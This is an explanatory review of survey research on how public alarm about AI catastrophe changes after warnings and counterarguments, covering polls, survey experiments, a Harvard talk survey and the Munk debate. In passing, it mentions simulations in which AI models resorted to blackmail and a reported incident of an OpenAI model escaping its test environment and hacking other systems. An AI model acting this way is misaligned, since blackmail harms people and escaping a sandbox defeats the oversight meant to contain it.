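# How durable public alarm about AI is after people hear the counterarguments

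## What counts as alarm about AI, and how its durability is measured

Public alarm about artificial intelligence (AI) is concern among people outside the field that the technology will do serious harm. The gravest concern is AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control, caused by advanced AI. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Much of the public seems to share the concern. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

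Pollsters usually measure concern about AI before people have heard a counterargument, meaning a reason against the warning or against a policy meant to address it. That concern may change once people hear one. It may also fade over weeks or months, or weaken when a particular bill attracts organised opponents.

### Two readings of a poll answer

One interpretation is that people improvise their answers to survey questions about AI. Few have thought much about whether AI could cause human extinction, so they have no fixed opinion to report and choose the option that fits whatever comes to mind, perhaps a film or a recent headline. If this is right, small changes in wording should shift the results considerably, and the same person should often answer differently a few months later. The first reasonable counterargument should greatly reduce concern, and a new warning should restore it just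 as easily.

A competing interpretation is that the answers express distrust of the companies or of rapid change in general, which people hold more firmly than any forecast about AI. If so, changing the wording of a question should change the percentages but not reverse the majority. Technical counterarguments should reduce concern only slightly and briefly, because the concern was never based on technical grounds. Some respondents might even accept a counterargument and still be worried.

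One piece of evidence favours settled distrust. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys that put different questions to randomly recruited samples. Wording affected the answers, and when the Pew Research Center offered a middle option, 37% took it. But negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, so the negative lean does not come from one pollster's phrasing. These results don't show how the same people would respond to a rebuttal. To work that out, it helps to know how people produce survey answers.

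### How people arrive at an answer

The dispute is much older than AI. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, analysed interviews that asked the same American voters the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Converse estimated that the figure for members of Congress would be 90%.

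People's first answers also predicted their third answers just as well as their second answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their second answers should have been the better predictor. On one question, about the roles of government and private enterprise in housing and electrical power, the data almost perfectly fitted a model in which some people have entirely stable opinions and everyone else answers as if by coin toss. Under this model, if thirteen in twenty people repeat their answer, only 30% have stable opinions, because half of the remaining 70% repeat theirs by chance. The model fitted other questions less well. People who had brought up a subject unprompted gave far more stable answers about it. Converse called such groups issue publics, and none of the eight he mapped included a clear majority of the electorate.

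Christopher Achen and others objected that the problem was vague questions, not vague opinions. The political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman thought both sides had missed something. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), they proposed that most people have reasons, which they called considerations, on both sides of most issues, and answer by averaging the ones that come to mind. Recent thoughts come to mind more easily. One of their respondents, a teacher, emphatically wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education. A month later, the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and never mentioned education.

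Such ambivalence is common. In *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1987) found that about two-thirds of respondents volunteered reasons on both sides of an issue over two interviews. Ambivalence also explains why question order can matter so much. In a Cold War experiment they describe, 37% of Americans said they would let communist reporters into the United States, but 73% said so when first asked about American reporters in Russia.

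Zaller's book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) added an account of where considerations come from. Magazinnik lays out the steps in the lecture slides *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*. People receive political messages, and receive more of them if they are attentive. They accept or reject each message, but they reject those that clash with their political leanings only if they know enough to notice the clash. When a pollster calls, they base their answers on the accepted considerations that come to mind most readily.

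A respondent might hold three worrying considerations about AI and one reassuring one. Counting worry as +1 and reassurance as −1, her average is (3 − 1)/4, or +0.5. If she is in a hurry and answers from one consideration drawn at random, she sounds worried 75% of the time. If she then hears and accepts two more reassuring considerations, her average falls to zero and the chance of a worried answer falls to 50%. If the new considerations count double while they are fresh, the reassuring side outweighs the worrying side by five to three, and the chance drops to 37.5%. It rises back to 50% as the freshness wears off, and to 75% if she forgets both new considerations. If she had rejected them at the outset, the chance would have stayed at 75% throughout.

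A second respondent has thirty worrying considerations and ten reassuring ones. She also sounds worried 75% of the time, so a pollster could not tell her apart from the first. But the same two counterarguments, each given the same weight as her existing considerations, lower that figure only to 71%. The improvised-answer and settled-distrust readings are therefore less opposed than they look, because both are guesses about how many considerations people hold, how lopsided those are, and how readily people accept new ones.

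In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), Zaller kept the core model of his earlier book but argued that he had given too little weight to opinions that political leaders cannot easily shape, such as fear of communism and hatred of taxes. Some opinions of this kind do not show up in polls. President Kennedy believed in 1963 that voters would throw him out if South Vietnam fell to communism, though polls at the time showed no such strong feeling. Nobody has yet established whether fear of AI is also hard for leaders to shape.

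### Five things that go by the name of concern

Pollsters and researchers apply the word "concern" to at least five different measurements:

- **Stated probability** is the number a respondent gives for the chance of AI catastrophe.
- **Worry** is how troubled a respondent reports being, as in Quinnipiac's question.
- **Priority** is agreement that the risk deserves attention alongside other large dangers.
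- **Policy support** is approval of regulation in general or of a specific rule.
- **Salience** is the weight an issue carries when people vote, act or name the country's main problems.

A counterargument can lower one measure of alarm without changing the others. Someone who lowers their estimate of the chance of extinction from 20% to 5% may still find that risk intolerable and call it a priority as firmly as before. People may support regulation even after they stop believing in catastrophe, because they want rules for other reasons, such as fraud or jobs. They may also stop supporting a bill while still believing in the risk, if the counterargument is that the bill would be expensive or would not work.

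For this reason, researchers do well to ask about the risk and the remedy separately. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has one seven-point item on whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to society and another on whether it requires regulation. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist and research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, suggested that people whose estimates of the risk differ tenfold might still agree on common-sense measures such as legal liability for AI systems. He gave no data on the policies themselves.

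Salience is the easiest of the five to overlook, because a respondent can sincerely endorse a position and never act on it. Zaller cites Gabriel Lenz's research on voters who adopt their party leaders' positions: "They parrot the party line, but do not vote it." Alarm about AI could likewise persist in every poll but have little effect on how people vote.

A measure can hold steady only because it started near its maximum. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard talk by Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argues that advanced AI threatens extinction. The median stated probability rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, when the most it could have risen was seven points.

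### What each study design can show

The Harvard survey is a pre-post study, in which researchers asked the same people the same questions before and after an event. This design shows whose views changed and in which direction, but without a control group it cannot separate the effect of the speaker's arguments from that of the moderator's objections, the mood of the room or answering the questions twice. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed both questionnaires, and all of them had chosen to attend. The event lasted only about an hour, so the survey cannot show whether any changes in opinion lasted.

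A survey experiment provides the missing control group. Researchers randomly assign respondents to see different material before answering, such as a warning alone (one-sided exposure), a warning together with the case against it (two-sided exposure), or nothing relevant. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains that random assignment lets researchers attribute differences between the groups to the material, apart from some random noise. These experiments measure the effect of a message that people had to read, usually minutes after they read it. Outside a survey, people may never encounter the counterargument, or may hear it many times from a politician they trust.

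Many researchers now combine the two designs and question respondents both before and after random assignment, which gives more precise estimates. But a person who has just typed "10%" may stick to it to be consistent. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston tested for this kind of distortion in 2021, found little of it, and recommended the combined design whenever possible. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* objects that their evidence comes from only six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly practised survey-takers.

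To learn whether an effect lasts, researchers must go back to the same people. The usual summary is the retained share, the effect at follow-up divided by the immediate effect:

retained share = (T₂ − C₂) / (T₁ − C₁)

T is the average answer in the group that saw the message and C is the average in the control group, with 1 marking the immediate measurement and 2 the follow-up. For example, if the average stated probability is 30% in the warning group and 20% in the control group straight away, and 26% and 22% a month later, the retained share is (26 − 22)/(30 − 20), or 40%. Without a control group, a researcher would compare 26% with the original 20% and report 60%, because they would attribute to the warning a two-point rise that had happened anyway, perhaps because of the news.

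All four averages must come from people who answered both times. Otherwise, if the least interested respondents drop out, their absence will look like persistence. The ratio is also unreliable when the immediate effect is small. If that effect is 2 percentage points with a margin of error of 2 points either way, the denominator could be close to zero and the retained share could be almost anything.

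A high retained share means that alarm lasts if the study tested a warning, but that reassurance lasts if it tested a counterargument. Neither figure measures the durability of alarm that people already felt before the study began. Evidence on that comes mostly from repeated polls that put the same question to a new sample each time. These polls track opinion through real events and arguments over years, but they cannot show which event moved opinion or which individuals changed their minds. If everyone in a country were like the respondent with three worrying considerations and one reassuring one, and each answered from a single consideration picked at random, every poll would show 75% worried, yet 37.5% of the population would have changed their answer between any two polls. A flat trend is therefore compatible with many people making up their answers on the spot. The wording of a question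 can also change between polls. Roser notes that Pew's 2021 question opened with a definition and used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs", although Pew reports the later answers as part of the same trend.

### Pleasing the researcher, and filling in the box

Participants who guess what a researcher hopes to find may answer accordingly, a distortion known as a demand effect. This is an obvious risk when people are asked about extinction, hear a warning about it, and are then asked the same question again. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested for demand effects with more than 12,000 participants in five replicated experiments. Telling some participants what the researchers expected did not change the experiments' measured effects. Even paying participants to give the expected answer did not consistently produce it. *How Serious Are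 Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review of experiments in economics, likewise concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

That is reassuring about online survey experiments, but less so about polls taken in a lecture hall while the speaker is still present. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that their audience may have felt social pressure to report higher risks, which anonymous polling could reduce but not remove.

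The answer format is a larger problem, at least for stated probability. Karger told 80,000 Hours that several hundred members of the public gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100. The researchers then showed the same people eight or ten known odds for comparison, such as the chance of dying by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times smaller, even though nobody had offered an argument about AI. When the researchers removed the longest odds from the list, several participants picked the lowest figure that remained, perhaps to indicate "very unlikely".

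Neither number clearly reflects what people believe. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a note on the same forecasting project, says people tend to treat tiny chances as zero until someone asks about them, and then to overweight them, which would make 2% too high. But "1 in X" answers can also be unreliable. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), readers can mistake a bigger denominator for a bigger risk, and so judge 1 in 700 likelier than 1 in 500. Officials can have trouble with small numbers too. Karger recalls Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, describing herself as an optimist about extinction from AI and putting the chance at about 15%.

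Asking people to choose from ranges also distorts the results. The lowest option at Harvard was "under 5%", so someone whose estimate was 1 in 30 million and someone whose estimate was 4% would have ticked the same box. Because Kestin and Soares scored each range at its midpoint, a move of one box counted as 10 percentage points at either end of the scale and 20 in the middle. Their question also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised the answers. Random assignment still allows a fair comparison between groups that answered in the same format, but the size of the difference in percentage points depends partly on that format.

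## How far a first warning about AI catastrophe moves people

The size of a warning's first effect limits how much alarm a rebuttal can undo. In most of the experiments on AI, one article, video or set of headlines raised people's average answer by 3% to 15% of the length of the answer scale. Researchers took nearly all of these measurements within minutes of the warning.

### Before and after an article or video

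Alexia Georgiadis ran one of the earliest tests, summarised in *Paper Summary* (2023) by the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to make the public more aware of threats to human survival. Georgiadis recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and split them into ten surveys of 50. Participants estimated the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, both before and after reading an article or watching a video, such as a short Vox explainer or a CNN segment about Stephen Hawking's warnings.

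The mean stated probability rose 6.8 percentage points, from 13.5% to 20.3%. On average, videos raised it 4.8 points more than articles did. The starting mean may be higher than the 2% median Karger reported for the general public partly because a few very high answers can raise a mean without changing the median.

Georgiadis also asked people which events were most likely to cause human extinction. After the article or video, 40% of them ranked AI higher than before or named it for the first time. This figure can't show a net change, because Georgiadis counted anyone who moved AI down the list as showing "no effect". If 25 people in 100 moved AI up at random and another 25 moved it down, Georgiadis would still report that awareness had risen in 25% of them. The mean stated probability doesn't have this problem, since falls cancel out rises. But the study had no control group, and Georgiadis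 did not contact anyone again later.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven new articles and videos, and also asked participants to rate their concern from 0 to 10. Concern rose least after a Fox News video, by 0.7 points, and most after items from The Economist and CNN, by 1.5 points. The average probability participants gave rose by about 4 percentage points after the least effective items and by 11 after the most effective, a Time essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for arguing that advanced AI would kill everyone.

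The Fox News video raised concern the least, yet it raised the mean stated probability by about 8 points. The Existential Risk Observatory suspected that a few very large changes were responsible, because the median had hardly moved. A mean rise of 8 points in a group of 50 could come from everyone moving by 8 points, or from five people moving by 80 and the rest not changing. Those two groups might respond very differently to a rebuttal.

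### Why "I am more concerned now" overstates the change

Some researchers don't measure people's views before they read a warning, but ask them afterwards whether it changed their views. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave 100 Americans one of four short texts about AI risk. The participants, 20 of whom were friends and family, spent about three minutes on the survey, including the reading. Afterwards, 79% said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 81% said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation.

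The answer options account for some of this. Participants could choose "less concerned", "no change", or one of three degrees of "more concerned", so someone who clicked at random would have reported greater concern 60% of the time. Wilson scored the answers from −1 for "less" to 3 for "much more". The average was 1.5, compared with 1 for random clicking.

A balanced set of options would not fully solve the problem. Few people remember exactly how worried they were three minutes ago, so they infer it from how they feel now and from how they think such a text should affect a reader. A before-and-after survey would record no change for someone who rated their concern at 7 out of 10 both times, but if that person found the text convincing, they may well tick "more concerned" as a way of agreeing with it. Wilson never asked how concerned people were before reading, so there is no way to check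 how many of the 79% were people whose concern had not risen.

Before-and-after surveys avoid this problem, but without a control group they still can't show how much of the change came from the warning itself.

### Tests with a control group

Bingaman and colleagues (2021) ran an early randomised test of a very weak warning, reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. They showed some Americans a single sentence that mentioned the possible end of humanity. Support for developing AI was 55% among those people and 58% among those who did not see the sentence. Adding pictures of menacing robots from films made no difference.

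The largest tests are in Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses in advance. One group read five headlines, each with a few introductory lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines like those in the New York Times.

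The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point version of the question in the third experiment, ratings rose by 0.31, but this increase was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the 69 hypotheses they had registered. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of those would look significant by chance alone.

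Dividing each effect by the length of its scale allows a rough comparison with the Observatory's results.

| Study | Compared with | Measure | Rise | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory, first study | Same people before | Stated probability, 0–100% | 6.8 | 7% |
| Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023 | Same people before | Stated probability, 0–100% | about 4 to 11 | 4–11% |
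| Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023 | Same people before | Concern, 0–10 | 0.7 to 1.5 | 7–15% |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Control group | Capability, 1–5 | 0.25 to 0.28 | 6–7% |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Control group | Capability, 1–10 | 0.31 | 3% |

The controlled effects are at the lower end of the range but not drastically smaller, even though headlines are a milder treatment than a whole article or video. The Observatory's results therefore seem unlikely to have come mostly from asking people twice. The comparison is inexact because the "capability" question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem, and Hoes and Gilardi themselves came to think this mixed up a harm's probability with its severity. Changing from a five-point scale to a ten-point one also halved the apparent effect within a single experiment.

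A few results fall outside this range. The median rose by 20 points in the self-selected Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed. But in the first of several AI Impacts polls, reported in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, people who read one argument were much more likely to lower their stated probability than to raise it.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test whether talk of extinction distracts the public from AI's present-day harms, as researchers who work on those harms have complained. They found no consistent evidence that it does. In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. The result most favourable to the complaint came from the second experiment, in which people shown the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points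 lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment, and in the third experiment it was small and in the opposite direction.

Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they saw. Fear of catastrophe seems to add to more ordinary worries, which were larger to begin with. If so, someone persuaded by an argument that AI won't cause extinction may still be quite worried about AI.

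### Frightening and hopeful versions

The tone of a warning also matters. For a master's project at Oxford, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles explained how AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused only on the dangers, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

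The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, but only 9% of its readers rated the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. The share who rated it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. Readers also found the article less credible than the others, which limited its effect.

Support for policy followed a different pattern. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one increased it slightly more than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The frightening one increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. Johanna suggests that readers of the hopeful article were more likely to believe that regulation would work. However, the project used only one article of each kind, so some other feature of the writing could explain the differences. Johanna also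 warns that the project tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

### A longer text, tested in 2026

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mostly studied whether describing AI in human terms affects readers, and found that it made little difference. To check that a single reading session could change views at all, they gave another group of Americans a "Doomsday" packet of seven or eight pages, with excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's research on AI models that resorted to blackmail in simulations. This group had 97 participants after the researchers excluded people who failed a reading test.

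Those participants came away with a more negative view of AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times as likely if their views had shifted as if they had not. Participants also had less confidence that testing could make AI safe, but their expectations about AI replacing human workers hardly changed.

The result on loss of control, the topic closest to AI catastrophe, was inconclusive, possibly because Hou and colleagues used different questions before and after. They first asked whether people agreed with fairly mild statements, such as that humans may become too reliant on AI, and later used more extreme ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. People who had become more afraid could easily report the same level of agreement with a more extreme statement. The questions about safety testing also changed, so the finding on societal impact, which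 used identical wording both times, is more reliable. Even there, Hou and colleagues tested only whether the group's average had changed, and did not compare it with the roughly 700 participants who had read neutral texts about AI.

### What makes a warning believable

Concrete stories seem to raise concern about AI more than statistics do. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward and colleagues measured the concern of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia before and after they read a short story about a harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but stories about an individual victim raised it more than versions that gave figures for the scale of the problem. Most of the stories were about harms such as deepfakes and biased facial recognition. This approach is harder to use for AI catastrophe, which has no victims yet, although the most compelling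 story was an invented one about someone harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed.

Describing a real incident might make warnings of AI catastrophe more convincing. For Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), researchers played messages about AI risk to focus groups, whose members turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the researchers instead described an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked into other systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, they no longer saw catastrophic risks as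 implausible scaremongering.

These groups were small and had no control condition, and the researchers changed other parts of the script between rounds. Still, the political difference is a reason to be cautious about the online experiments, because paid survey panels often lean left. In the study by Hou and colleagues, 43% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and 26% were Republicans or leaned Republican. Engagious also found in July that participants supported all six proposed safety policies whether or not they were worried about catastrophe.

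### Raising concern and prompting action

A warning can raise concern without moving people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The study tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

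Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation, and the paper argues for campaigning on everyday harms. The test therefore supports a strategy that its authors favour. They still consider catastrophe a real danger, and hope that rules prompted by smaller harms will also help to prevent it.

The method can only rank messages against each other. If each of the 18 would persuade a third of the public to sign a petition, one would still come last. With only three messages per theme, a single badly received one can also lower the theme's average, as happened with mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues did not measure anyone's views before and after, or check whether anyone later signed anything.

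The researchers explain the poor result for existential risk partly by the theory that people become defensive when reminded of death and so dismiss the message, though they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of this for AI. Johanna's experiment gives reason to doubt this, at least as a general rule, because the most frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Its readers were also slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information and talk to others about AI risk. People may simply take the warning seriously and still find the prospect of losing a job, or of harm to a child, a more pressing reason to act.

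## What happens when people also hear the case against AI catastrophe

Almost nobody in the experiments described so far heard counterarguments to the warning. Outside a survey, people who hear that AI could cause human extinction are likely to soon hear that it couldn't, or that other problems matter more. The few studies that include such counterarguments have mixed results. In a small American poll, people who read a warning followed by unanswered counterarguments mostly lowered their stated probability of AI catastrophe. At Harvard, an audience that heard a speaker answer counterarguments became more worried.

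### The objections people raise

*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gives the most detailed picture of what ordinary sceptics think. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published the statement, which is about the risk of extinction from AI, in May 2023. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. The researchers then recruited another 1,101 Americans through Prolific, asked whether they agreed with the statement and why, and sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed into themes. One comment could count towards several themes.

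| Objection | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems are more important | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not intelligent, conscious or independent enough | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The most common objection was that other threats, such as nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, deserved more attention. People can hold this view and still think AI is dangerous, and as Rethink Priorities points out, they might still support action on it. The statement's comparison of AI with other threats probably prompted some of these replies. Younger people raised this objection more often than older people (43% to 28%). Only about 7% of the whole sample wrote that AI would not cause extinction,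 and some of them were worried about other harms from AI.

The "not yet" objection depends on what AI can do at the time. In 2023, one person found it reassuring that Siri couldn't take dictation reliably. Another recalled writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". That kind of reassurance is harder to find now. Kestin and Soares note that AI reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters had expected.

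People who trusted humans to control AI often said that a computer can do only what it is programmed to do, or that someone could switch it off. Rethink Priorities suspected that many of these objections came from misunderstandings, and suggested testing whether correcting them would change people's minds. But people may not know their real reasons for disagreeing, or may have several, so refuting the one they wrote down might do little to change their minds. An objection that satisfies a sceptic also may not reassure someone who is already worried.

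This list doesn't include an objection that is common in public debate, which is that the warnings are hype that companies encourage because it makes their products seem powerful. The nearest theme was science fiction, at 2.9%. People who don't volunteer an objection may still agree with it when someone else raises it. The conservatives in the Engagious focus groups, who were unmoved when they heard that the heads of AI companies were worried, might have been receptive to the hype objection.

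Prominent sceptics also make more philosophical objections. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks the investor Marc Andreessen's argument into numbered steps. Andreessen holds that claims about AI destroying humanity are extraordinary and so need extraordinary proof, yet yield no testable predictions. He also thinks it is contradictory to imagine an AI capable enough to destroy the world but so limited that a software bug or blind obedience to a rule could make it go wrong. None of the themes in the public's comments closely resembles this argument.

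### A poll that printed the counterarguments

In 2024 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, polled about 570 Americans in four rounds for *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants first estimated how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven short arguments, said whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

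AI Impacts initially listed counterarguments under each argument without replying to them. One argument is that humans dominate other species because of their superior abilities, so an AI with even greater abilities would dominate humans. One counterargument on the group's website is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but do not obviously dominate them.

Of the 40 people who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their stated probability, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. A sign test shows how surprising this would be if the material had no tendency to push people either way. In that case, each of the 28 people who moved would be as likely to go up as down, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 21 to 7, in either direction, is

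p = 2 × [C(28,0) + C(28,1) + … + C(28,7)] / 2²⁸ ≈ 0.013

where C(28,k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 28. So a split this uneven would happen by chance about once in 80 polls.

AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their stated probability, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The mean rose by about 1.3%, excluding people who read a sham argument for comparison. The same sign test on roughly 100 rises and 75 falls gives a p-value of about 0.07, so even the unopposed arguments did not clearly raise people's estimates.

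About the same share of people raised their estimate whether they saw counterarguments (18%) or not (20%). But 53% of those who saw counterarguments lowered their estimate, compared with 15% of those who didn't. If the counterarguments caused this difference, they did more than cancel out the argument above them, because many people ended up less worried than when they began.

There are reasons to doubt that they did. Forty people is a tiny sample, and AI Impacts compared separate rounds of polling instead of randomly assigning people to see counterarguments or not. The rounds may have differed in other ways, such as who took part.

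The answer format also made a large difference. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider and others clicked on a range. Estimates changed much more often with the slider, partly because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. But the extra changes went in both directions, so they can't easily explain why three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. Starting estimates were much lower with the ranges, perhaps because options such as "under 1%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

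AI Impacts presented the sham argument as a reason AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to making music. Two of the ten real arguments were less effective than the sham at getting people to raise their estimates, and only two were rated more compelling. Some people may have meant that the sham was a good argument about music. Still, if an irrelevant paragraph works about as well as a real argument, some of the changes in people's estimates must come from something other than reasoning about AI.

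Some answers make little sense as reasoning. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for being compelling, then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. The argument least likely to raise people's estimates was that experts take the risk seriously. A reader of the AI Impacts post suggested this was because the argument gave 5% as an example of an expert estimate, while the participants' mean was 24% and their median 11%, so people who trusted the experts would have had to lower their own estimates.

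### A Harvard audience that heard objections answered

The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed in March 2026 also heard objections, but heard replies to them too. Soares first spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments collected from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. One counterargument was that large language models learn from human writing, so they may understand human goals and values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

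Among the 89 people who completed both questionnaires, the mean stated probability rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range. A sign test gives a p-value of about 0.0001, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The people who knew least about the subject moved the most.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change, in percentage points |
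|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The groups had given similar estimates beforehand, so newcomers didn't simply have more room to rise. The pattern fits Zaller and Feldman's model, in which new considerations matter less to people who already hold many. However, the researchers asked about familiarity only after the event, and people whom Soares had just persuaded may have been more inclined to say they had known little before.

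Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections. This is possible, but the fall among experts came from just two people.

People also became more confident in their estimates. The share who were "very" or "completely" confident rose from 17% to 28%, and newcomers' confidence rose the most. Confidence is one part of attitude strength (how certain, important and well rehearsed an opinion is), so the increase might make the new estimates harder to reverse. But nobody contacted the respondents again to check, and the survey had a self-selected audience and no control group. Soares is also an author of both the survey and the book the talk was about, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

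### Does answering the objection make the difference?

The results of these two studies would make sense together if counterarguments reassured people only when nobody answered them. A reader of the AI Impacts post proposed testing this by printing a reply under each counterargument. The reader hoped the replies would remove the effect of merely seeing that a counterargument exists, leaving only the effect of the original argument.

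An unanswered counterargument could lower someone's estimate in two ways. It might convince them that a step in the original argument is wrong, or it might show them that informed people disagree, which is a reason for caution even if they can't judge who is right. A reply could undo the first effect more easily than the second, because people would still know that the argument was disputed.

The number of points on each side could matter too. Most of the arguments on the AI Impacts website have two or three counterarguments below them. If the poll used the same text, someone who weighed every point equally would have found the sceptics' case stronger. At Harvard, by contrast, Soares opened with the case for alarm and could respond to each objection from Kestin, who was there to challenge him rather than to persuade the audience of the other side.

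But the studies differ in too many other ways to show that the replies were responsible. The Harvard audience listened to a live speaker for an hour, while the AI Impacts participants read a short text. The median estimate at Harvard was in the 40–60% range before the event began, compared with 11% in the AI Impacts polls. The Harvard audience may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. If Soares had ignored every objection, the audience might have become just as worried, or more.

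A fair test would randomly assign people to read the warning alone, the warning with counterarguments, or the warning with counterarguments and replies. The third version might prepare people for objections they hear later, which is the idea behind inoculation.

### A debate in which both sides could reply

In June 2023 an audience heard four well-known researchers debate the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for it, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Each gave a six-minute opening statement and a short rebuttal, followed by about 40 minutes of open discussion and closing statements.

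The two sceptics disagreed considerably, according to the summary in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023). LeCun accepted that AI could surpass humans but expected people to keep it docile and avoid building unsafe systems. He thought the risk of catastrophe was about as small as the risk from an asteroid. Mitchell didn't expect AI to surpass humans in the foreseeable future. She dismissed the danger as hype and science fiction, and said that focusing on it drew attention away from AI's real, short-term harms.

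Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion that AI was an existential threat and 33% opposed it, and 92% said that they might change their minds. The voting system apparently broke down, so the organisers asked people to vote by email after the debate. An early result put support at 61%, but the final count was 64%. The sceptics won under the debate's rules because support had fallen, although nearly two-thirds of voters still supported the motion.

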